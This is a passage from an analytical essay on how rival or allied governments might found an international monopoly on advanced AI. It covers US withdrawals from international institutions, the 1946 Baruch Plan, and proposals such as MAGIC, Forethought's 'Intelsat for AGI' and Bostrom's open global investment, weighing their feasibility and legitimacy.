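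The United States has also pulled back financially. In 2025 the administration dismantled USAID, the main American agency for foreign aid. The United States must still pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and about 26% of its peacekeeping budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, but it has paid late and only in part. GZERO's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* reports that in September 2026 Washington paid $725 million of overdue dues to keep its vote in the General Assembly and still owed $1.3 billion. The UN cut its 2026 budget by 7%, to $3.45 billion. Other members have also fallen behind. Unpaid regular dues from all member states reached a record of about $1.57 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*.

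In April 2025 the administration also put tariffs on imports from most of the world, allies included. The threat of tariffs had already raised questions about American alliances and the future of the trading system, as the political scientist Joseph Nye (2025) wrote the month before. In *What comes after America's retreat?*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2026) treats tariffs as one half of an American withdrawal and the "Trump Corollary", announced in the national security strategy of December 2025, as the other.

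The United States remains in the UN and NATO, and also in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, where, as Vindobona explains, it can negotiate directly with Russia. Brookings' *Whose rules* found US withdrawals "far less sweeping than anticipated", although the January 2026 list makes that judgement harder to defend.

Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "to the victor belong the spoils". He was talking about an oil deal with Venezuela, but the phrase sums up the choice Ikenberry hoped victors would reject. In the same speech, according to GZERO, Trump rejected any international constraints on AI.

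### Did the leader stay bound?

In the interview with Maben, Ikenberry said the collapse of the order had become more likely than when he defended its prospects in 2018. He said Trump's government was "actively trying to dismantle the system". But he thinks institutions are very hard to destroy. An American president cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, though he can hollow it out. Other bodies may continue with less money or more Chinese influence, and countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to keep them going until a later American government returns.

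*After Victory* presents institutions as a way to limit the strongest state, whereas the claim here is that they survive after that state has stopped accepting limits. An AI monopoly could likewise keep its treaty and offices after the host had taken back control of the models, which would do little to reassure the other members.

Ikenberry's critics see less restraint to explain. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, says that American officials of both parties once believed a liberal order would be good for the United States as well as the world. If that belief produced the restraint, a government without it would behave differently regardless of its treaties. Skidelsky thinks that the hegemon was "in practice unaccountable" even when the system worked, and that no power can sustain that role indefinitely.

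Schweller's test is inconclusive because it depends on whether the United States is in decline. Skidelsky thinks American commitments have come to exceed American resources, in which case the withdrawals fit the older realist view that institutions weaken along with the state that built them. Kagan thinks the United States could have kept the order going and chose not to. That would be a serious problem for Ikenberry's theory, which expects a far-sighted leader to protect its position while it is still strong. Neither account suggests that institutions kept the United States from withdrawing.

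Commentators also disagree about how permanent the break will be. Kagan says the American-led order is over (WBUR, *Trump is abandoning the American-led international order, creating a less secure world*, 2026). The former US official Philip Gordon, in *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), thinks the United States can still restore it. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts that regional orders will overlap around weakened global institutions, and Crebo-Rediker, in *The Broken Economic Order*, thinks the next president should not try to bring back the old economic system. Nye thought the answer might not be clear before 2029. Ikenberry's theory allows for delayed costs, so a few years of withdrawals cannot refute its weaker version.

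Trump's withdrawals count against the strong version of the argument, because he left dozens of bodies on his own authority and no other member could stop him. The limits that held best were backed by a specific law or penalty. Leaving NATO requires Congress, and a state that falls too far behind on its UN dues loses its vote, which was enough to get $725 million from a government that disliked the UN. Ikenberry wants Congress to take back power over tariffs and security from the president, because allies now know that American voters can elect a president like Trump twice. Members of an AI monopoly with an American host would have the same worry about every election. They would be safer if leaving or rewriting the founding terms required a vote in Congress as well as a decision by the president.

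## A monopoly founded by the consent of rival powers

Rival governments will found an AI monopoly together only if each expects to do better inside it than by continuing alone. Unlike most members of a coalition of allies, each rival has its own frontier project, so the terms must compensate it for closing that project.

### What each rival must gain

Suppose states A and B are racing for sole control of superintelligence, which is worth 100 units to the winner. Each state loses 15 units to spending, accidents and the risk of war. If A has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 45 units to A (60 minus 15) and 25 to B (40 minus 15). A joint monopoly avoids the losses from racing, so the states can share the full 100 units. Any division that gives A more than 45 and B more than 25 leaves both better off.

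These illustrative numbers assume that the two governments agree about A's chances. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, A will want at least 65 units and B at least 45, which is 110 in total when only 100 are available. A deal is possible only if the two estimates together exceed 100% by no more than the combined cost of the race, which is 30% of the prize here. Overconfidence can therefore prevent a deal that would have helped both sides. Evidence that the race is dangerous can make agreement easier, because it raises both sides' estimates of that cost.

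Each state must also believe that it will get its share. If A hosts the joint laboratory, B may ask to hold some of the chips as security.

### Holdouts, and why wider treaties tend to be weaker

A state can demand more if the treaty cannot work without it. Suppose five states could each build frontier AI, and each expects 15 units from a race. A monopoly that all five join is worth 100, but it fails if any of them stays out. The first four need at least 15 units each, so the last to sign can ask for as much as 40. Every state wants to sign last, which delays the treaty.

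Founders can weaken a holdout by letting the treaty take effect without it, if a single outsider can't break the ban. With AI, whether it can depends on chips. A poor country without large data centres has little power to hold out, while the Netherlands has a lot, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Holdouts win special favours for themselves, but reluctant members can also weaken the rules for everyone, because a treaty with a single rule for all has to be less strict to attract more members. Suppose ten states would accept resident foreign inspectors in their data centres, twenty more would accept only scheduled visits, and a hundred others would agree only to report on themselves. The treaty could have ten members with resident inspectors, thirty with scheduled visits, or 130 with self-reporting.

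Founders can reduce this trade-off by giving members different duties, or by paying reluctant states to accept stricter ones. The founders may also need fewer members than a climate treaty, because few countries can train frontier models. But those members must include the United States and China, which may be the least willing to admit inspectors.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an AI monopoly founded by rivals is a 1946 American plan to give an international body control of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. In January, the UN General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling the technology. A committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan in March.

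The committee thought that inspection alone would not work, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind. The committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would be left with all of them if the Authority collapsed.

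Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he still proposed that the Authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. He also argued that a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant is a clear warning, and inspectors need not work out what its owners intend. The same reasoning would apply to a large AI training run outside a monopoly's data centres.

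Baruch's main addition was a proposal to stop any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using its veto to block punishment for atomic violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He feared that a government could seize one of the Authority's plants and build a bomb within a year, leaving little time for debate.

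The order of the steps favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a system of control was working, and only "subject of course to our constitutional processes". The Authority would survey the world's uranium as one of its first tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Americans would learn where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and could then abandon the plan, having given up little.

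### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would keep its veto. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In July Gromyko said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he still thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

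The two governments' public positions moved closer that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a scientific adviser's warning that Moscow appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still rejected any punishment that could not be vetoed.

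On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's main principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the Netherlands had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the members agreed on, but did not press the idea. The vote was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

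The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Security Council asked the commission for further reports, and in 1948 the United States proposed suspending its work. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The commission stopped working in 1949, but the General Assembly did not formally dissolve it until 1952, so histories give different years for its end.

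### Consent when one side already has the weapon

The plan's opponents within the American government saw that the exchange was lopsided. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The side that holds a weapon can usually offer to give it up later, while the other side has to open its territory now. The weaker side then has to trust the stronger one just when the stronger one has least to lose by breaking its word.

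Both governments also thought they could do well without an agreement. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and some valued the bomb as a source of diplomatic pressure. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and believed he could catch up. This is the case in the worked example where the two sides are too confident for any division to satisfy both. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

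Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, a problem even for a government that wanted the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its survival. Inspectors of an AI monopoly might similarly learn where a country's main data centres are and how they are defended.

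The veto received more attention than it deserved. Several delegates privately thought Baruch's clause banning vetoes was "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, and Acheson and Wallace thought it mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with anything up to war, whatever the voting rules. The ban would matter more against a small state with a powerful protector. Baruch made so much of the clause in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

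The ten votes are weak evidence of consent, because they did not include the Soviet Union's, which mattered most. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American", and the balance of votes gave him reason to think so. If one rival's friends held a safe majority in an AI monopoly, the other rival would see it in much the same way.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better procedures would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because it had several independent reasons to fail. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that people who study AI tend to draw cautionary lessons from this history. The plan is a single case, however, and the United States and China differ from the powers of 1946 in ways that could make agreement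 easier or harder. China already has advanced models, so the two are closer to equal, and Zaidi and Dafoe think parity might have made a fair exchange easier to find in 1946. But they expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which a further advantage in AI stops being useful, as a further nuclear advantage does once a country's forces can survive a first strike.

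### MAGIC, a consortium for the whole world

Like the Baruch Plan, the 2023 MAGIC proposal would reserve the dangerous work for one international body. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning outside training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, had probably taken more than that.

Inside the facility, researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and move to more capable systems only if they succeeded. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would also start with narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, whose results they could give to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, along with a way to share the profits.

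Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that inclusion conflicts with security, so they want wide participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Scientists would have to pass strict background checks and work in separate groups on computers isolated from the internet. They could face prison for disclosing secrets. The facility might stand in a country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

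This helps with the trade-off between membership and strictness, but it creates two classes of member. Most states would give up the right to build advanced AI without being able to see what the laboratory is building. They would need another way to check that it keeps its promises, and the proposal contains no voting rule that would give them one. It also does not say how to persuade rivals to join. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them.

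Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It is a poor precedent for a monopoly, because industry had safer chemicals to switch to. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute. It then considers an international monopoly as a final alternative. A joint laboratory might serve as a substitute, since a government that closed its own project would still get some of the benefits it wanted from that project.

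### What later proposals keep and drop

Later proposals separate the ban from the laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, with commentary, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It keeps MAGIC's worldwide prohibition but drops the joint facility that would be exempt from it. This removes the danger of one body holding all the power and spares the parties an argument over who runs the laboratory, but they would have to give up the technology without getting a share of it in return. The drafters use historical examples to show that governments can put such measures in place, not that the measures would work. They also expect governments to spread the provisions over several agreements.

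*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also from 2025, divides the work among four institutions. One would regulate companies at home, another would check compliance internationally, and a third would limit the spread of dangerous AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. The fourth is a development project led by the United States with its allies. Rivals could join the first three without taking part in the fourth, so the design keeps a single project but does not found it on rivals' consent. Forethought's 2026 design, with its founding group of allies, makes a similar choice.

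A few people still want the original bargain. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which campaigns for a treaty led by the United States and China and lobbies people who might influence Trump. He says a better negotiating method would make such a treaty likely to prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism. That confidence is hard to justify, because the Baruch Plan failed over its terms as well as how it was negotiated.

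Nuclear history after 1946 suggests why most proposals have become more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a weaker version of Baruch's Authority (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). It inspects and regulates but does not own the world's nuclear materials. These weaker terms brought in the Soviet Union, which had refused the stronger agency, but did not give anyone a monopoly. By 1957 prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the planners of 1946 believed, so owning every mine was no longer practical. Some countries, including India and Pakistan, accepted peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons.

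### How much a government's signature proves

A monopoly founded by a treaty among all the major powers could claim a right to close laboratories on their territory because their governments had agreed to it. Neither a small coalition nor a conqueror could claim that the states outside it had agreed. Baruch appealed to more than the agreement of governments when he told the commission that its members represented the peoples of the world, and that "the peoples do not belong to the governments".

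The commission did not fit that description. One member was Stalin's government, which allowed no opposition. The plan also depended on controlling uranium, and the richest known ore came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo. The Congolese lived under colonial rule and had no delegate, so Belgium could have signed away control of the mine without asking them.

A treaty between the United States and China would raise a similar objection. If Buchanan and Keohane are right that a tyranny cannot pass on a right it does not have, Beijing's signature would not by itself give an AI monopoly a right to rule Chinese citizens. The signature would still be worth seeking, because the Chinese government can close laboratories that no foreign inspector could reach, and leaving China out would not represent its people any better. But the monopoly would need other grounds for its authority over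 people who had no say, such as evidence that it benefits them and respects their rights.

Voters who approve a treaty when the laboratory builds tools for medical research have not clearly approved superintelligence ten years later. Legislatures could vote again at each step of MAGIC's planned expansion, though Hausenloy and colleagues leave the decision to expand to researchers' judgement of safety. Repeated votes would make the consent more meaningful, but would also give each legislature a chance to hold out for concessions.

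Weak states might sign only to keep their access to chips. One test of a state's consent is whether it would have signed if the founders had left it alone. The founders could object that nobody is entitled to chips that might endanger everyone. That may well be right, but then the danger justifies the restriction, and the signature adds almost nothing to the justification.

Consent therefore means most when it comes from the United States and China, since either could refuse and keep building. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence that other countries accept the monopoly. The two could divide the benefits of AI and keep countries such as India or Brazil from developing their own AI, which would impose the monopoly on the rest of the world.

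### Where agreement stands in late 2026

No agreement in force or under negotiation by December 2026 would found a monopoly. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The two governments also plan a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

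The two leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, where China hosted a summit of Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Each side can interpret an unwritten understanding as it likes, so it is easy to reach, but it would be hard to show that either had broken it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, supports the principle but told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

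These steps are much smaller than the American offer of 1946. The United States had the lead then, and it formally proposed to hand its most powerful technology to an international body. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to close its country's frontier projects. Unlike Baruch's plan, though, the incident channel would let both sides give and receive the same kind of information from the start. Small, equal exchanges like this avoid the problem Wallace described, but they commit neither side to much.

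Britain wants a wider agreement on AI, the proposed Manchester Compact. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he hoped to secure it among the G-20, a group of major economies, while Britain leads the group in 2027. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them but said it was highly uncertain about this.

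American policy is the main obstacle. In Shenzhen Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said that the technology needs watching. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but the G-20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs the agreement of Trump's government as well as China's. Independent verification will probably be the hardest principle to keep in a text that all the members will sign.

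## A monopoly founded by a narrow coalition

A few allied governments could found an AI monopoly on terms they settle among themselves, without waiting for their rivals to agree, and invite other countries to join later. Talks tend to go faster with fewer parties. Nine governments form 36 pairs that might disagree, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Allies also start with more in common. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through their Five Eyes partnership, so they would not have to invent rules for handling sensitive information.

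A small group can also set stricter terms, because only willing governments take part. In the earlier example, the ten states that would accept resident inspectors could begin on their own, but they would have difficulty later getting the others to join.

### Starting strict and growing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that international organisations that start small and admit members gradually tend to reach deeper cooperation than those that start with nearly everyone. Cooperation is deeper when members change their behaviour more.

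*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) explains the model with an example of eleven states that pollute the same sea. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest, and members vote on a single limit for all of them. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, they choose state 6's preferred limit, the middle one. If only states 1 to 5 join, they choose state 3's, which is much stricter. The other six keep polluting, so the smaller group is not necessarily better. But the founders can admit them one at a time, as each becomes willing to accept something close to the founders' limit.

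Gilligan notes that Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds vote. In his example, that rule would help a strict limit survive the arrival of new members. With eleven members, any change would need eight votes. If the limit were at state 4's preferred level, only seven states would want to loosen it, so it would stay. Once everyone had joined, the founders' original limit would loosen a little, to somewhere between what states 4 and 5 prefer, but not all the way to state 6's preferred level. The same rule would also protect a loose initial limit. If all eleven had begun at state 8's level, only seven would want a stricter limit, too few to change it.

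Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between more members and deeper cooperation appears only when all members must adopt the same policy. Many treaties do not require this. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave each country its own limit. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over separate limits, so admitting a reluctant state does not force others to do less, and excluding it only loses its contribution. He notes that the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies, and that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted very protectionist countries such as India almost from the start.

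An AI monopoly falls between these cases. Its ban on outside frontier training has to be nearly the same for everyone, because letting any country train its own frontier model would break the monopoly. But the terms on what each country pays and receives can vary, so the founders could bring in a reluctant country by offering more money or access without weakening the ban. If they can afford to do this, they have less reason to start with a small coalition.

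Evidence from trade gives some support to starting with a small coalition. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how much the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade. Both had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. But the number of members may not be the cause. Gilligan notes that much of the GATT's growth in membership came from former colonies of its members, which it admitted as a formality. An AI coalition that admitted countries only after checking that they had closed their frontier projects might lose less of its effectiveness as it grew.

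Gilligan also distinguishes between benefits that members can withhold from outsiders and benefits that they cannot. A ban that makes a catastrophe less likely also protects countries that never joined, which tempts states to stay out and keep building. To attract members, a coalition needs something it can withhold, such as advanced chips or the use of its models.

### Joining because staying out has become worse

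Countries may join a coalition even though they would have preferred that it never existed. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber studied the European Monetary System, which from 1979 limited how far members' exchange rates could move. He argues that Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred to keep the floating exchange rates they had before, and joined only because France and Germany could have gone ahead without them. Once the two largest economies had decided to leave the old system, it was no longer available. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* makes a similar argument about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Gruber writes that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments, but that they agreed to something they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked".

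Suppose a country's position is worth 50 units before a coalition forms. Once the coalition exists, staying outside is worth 20 and joining is worth 35. The country joins, even though it is then 15 units worse off than before the coalition formed. Its signature looks the same as that of a country that gained 15 units by joining. Theories that explain cooperation by its benefits to every member cannot explain why the first country joined.

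In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's later book on the subject, Rosecrance praises this as a new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power concerns would suggest staying out. He disagrees with Gruber about why states now do less to balance against strong powers. The disagreement matters for AI because Gruber's reluctant joiners were friends of the states that went ahead. Italy did not have to fear that France and Germany would use a currency system to disarm it. A state facing a coalition that might soon have superintelligence would have more to fear, both from joining and from staying out.

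The later history of Gruber's reluctant members is mixed. In September 1992 currency traders forced both the pound and the lira out of the European exchange-rate mechanism. Italy rejoined in 1996 and later adopted the euro, while Britain did neither. In 2017 the United States, NAFTA's strongest member, wanted to rewrite the agreement's terms and threatened to leave, while Canada and Mexico fought to keep it. Both had once disliked the agreement but had since built their industries around it, which is consistent with Ikenberry's idea of increasing returns.

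### Whether latecomers consent

Gruber's latecomers did not consent by the earlier test, because they would have kept the old arrangement if the founders had left them alone. But they had no right to make the founders keep it too. France and Germany were free to link their own currencies, just as two shops are free to merge even if a third shop loses its customers as a result.

An AI coalition that only combined its members' own research would be in a similar position. If it also denied chips to outsiders to make them close their laboratories, it would be deliberately making refusal worse for them. Signing to escape that treatment is much closer to submission than to consent.

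The founders might not need latecomers' consent. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. On this view, a coalition that benefited latecomers could claim some right to their compliance. Its authority over them would depend on its results, as a conqueror's would, even if its authority over the founders rested on real agreement.

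### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote a concrete plan for a narrow founding. The version Forethought published includes a draft treaty. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that a group of mostly Western governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He says many of the plan's details are probably wrong, and he doesn't intend to develop it further for now.

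The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought considers essential to making advanced chips. Each of these four could hold up an agreement by refusing to supply the project, so the plan makes them founders. A coalition would need few suppliers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control.

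Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China would not be a founder either, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to include it. Both could join later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. The project would therefore depend on chips from a non-founder that China claims as its own.

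Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations without the project's approval. They would also have to let the project check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it. Companies in member countries could keep building smaller models.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would speed up AI development, which is unusual for a safety proposal. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He thinks the chance to get that far ahead may not last, because if spending keeps rising, the largest training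 run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may be unwilling to pay for one ten times as large.

Forethought divides countries into members, outsiders "in good standing" and everyone else. To be in good standing, an outsider must not have attacked members, including by hacking, and others must be able to verify that it has not trained a model above the threshold without permission.

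| | Member | Outsider in good standing | Outsider not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | In proportion to its investment | Part of a reserved 10% of the equity | None |
| The project's models and AI products | Yes | Yes | No AI-related trade |
| Right to buy the most advanced chips | Yes | No | No |
| Promise that AI will not be used to violate its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row could frighten some countries as much as it reassures others, because a state that loses its good standing also loses the project's promise to respect its independence. The project would decide which states are in good standing, so it would make the rule, judge whether others had kept it, and benefit from excluding them.

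The United States would buy 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. Later members, companies and private investors could buy the remaining 23%. If every country in the world qualified, India would receive about 1% for free, because it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

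Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks the country would not join otherwise. It also thinks the most likely alternative is American domination of AI anyway, through private companies or a government project.

### Why the United States would agree, and how much allies could ask

Allies would offer Washington money, skilled researchers, first claim on new chips, and help in keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals. Forethought says they could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, ban their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets to it, or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Some states could threaten cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Forethought accepts that such threats are far from current politics, but expects governments to act differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing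 out could leave them powerless.

For the same reason, Forethought wants the other democracies to form a group before they negotiate with the United States. Together they would have more bargaining power than if each negotiated alone.

Forethought adds that the threats may not need to be credible, because the United States gives up so little. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also means the allies gain little from it. If they want real limits on American power, they have to ask for a larger concession, and then Washington will test whether they mean their threats. It can also pressure them in return. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, partly because of American pressure, and those machines contain American parts.

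According to Forethought, if American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, they will mainly value help with the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much larger costs, and allies will be more willing to carry out their threats. An international project is more likely in the second case, but Forethought thinks the first is more likely to occur.

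*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a more gradual route to a similar coalition. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot project and increase their investment if it went well. They would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and negotiate with adversaries last. This would let the partners learn whether they can trust one another before giving up their own projects. But according to the paper, building such institutions could take years or decades, which may be too slow if AI develops quickly.

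### Democracies or everyone

Forethought admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It considers a UN-led project more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible, more prone to Security Council deadlock and more likely to need concessions to authoritarian governments.

In its note on world government, Forethought asks who should control a project that might end up ruling everyone. Its least controversial argument is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, so pushing for one could make any international project less likely. The United States could then be left to act alone, which might end in something like autocracy.

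Feasibility also affects legitimacy directly, because under Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit test, a better alternative counts against an institution only if it is feasible. But a UN-led project is unrealistic largely because Washington would reject it, and a government should not be able to make its own plan legitimate by refusing a better one. The other eight founders have a better excuse, because they cannot change the American position and must choose among the remaining options.

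Forethought's second argument is about how many people a government represents. Going from one dictator to a government that represents 100 million people increases that number by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. Forethought concludes that avoiding autocracy matters far more than including everyone. It adds that even a government that represents all 8 billion people would leave out most beings whose interests matter, because they are future people, animals or digital minds.

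By Forethought's measure, a dictator bringing nine friends into government would be as large a gain as extending the vote from 800 million people to the whole world, because both changes multiply the number of people represented by ten. But the wider vote would give a say to more than seven billion people who had none. Forethought is concerned with the diversity of moral views in government, and the first few additions may well matter most for that. Legitimacy is different because each excluded person can object to being ruled without a say, and pointing out that animals and future people also have no vote does not answer that objection. Forethought's argument is a better reason to fear autocracy than to leave out most of the world.

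Forethought argues, most controversially, that including everyone in an AGI project might make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country. In the countries most likely to join such a project, 31% did.

The difference is large, but the survey asked people about governing their own countries. Someone who wants a strong leader at home may strongly oppose a foreign one with power over the world, and may also think democracy is a good system. If the 64% is a share of people rather than countries, a few populous countries could account for most of it. And 31% is still a large minority. In any case, whether an AI monopoly became a dictatorship would probably depend more on the leaders and officials who control it than on the public.

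Forethought has a better argument about leaders. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than one picked at random. Each member also fears losing power to the others and will insist on checks. The median leader's view protects the members only if it decides what happens, which is doubtful when one country holds 52% of the votes.

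### Selling shares instead of signing a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different way of bringing in outsiders, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom is undecided between one company and several, and only the single-company version would be a monopoly. In that version, friendly governments could make it harder for competitors to get chips, and the company could buy up its rivals.

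This plan requires less of outsiders than Forethought's does. A government could buy shares without closing its own laboratories or signing anything, and sell them if it disliked how the company behaved. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would defend the company's property rights to protect their own money, so the plan could rely on laws that people already trust. Governments could also regulate the company's products at home and seize any data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises.

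Bostrom argues that selling shares would also be fairer than a project run by one government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. World stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the figure would be about 0.96.

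The same calculation gives about 0.91 for a project that the citizens of Forethought's nine founding countries owned equally. That is no worse than selling shares, although the founders would not share equally. The measure also treats influence as if it were money. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

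Buying shares shows that investors accept the company's rules for investors, but not that they or anyone else accept its right to be the only developer. The plan also relies on the United States to keep its promise not to take over the most valuable company in the world. A treaty would at least give the other founders a formal claim against Washington, while a foreign shareholder would probably have to sue in an American court.

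### How the excluded might respond

Most countries have no frontier AI project and could not afford one. To be in good standing, they would give up only the option to build one, which they were unlikely to use, and they would get a share of profits and access to the models. Many would probably accept, whether or not they liked the terms.

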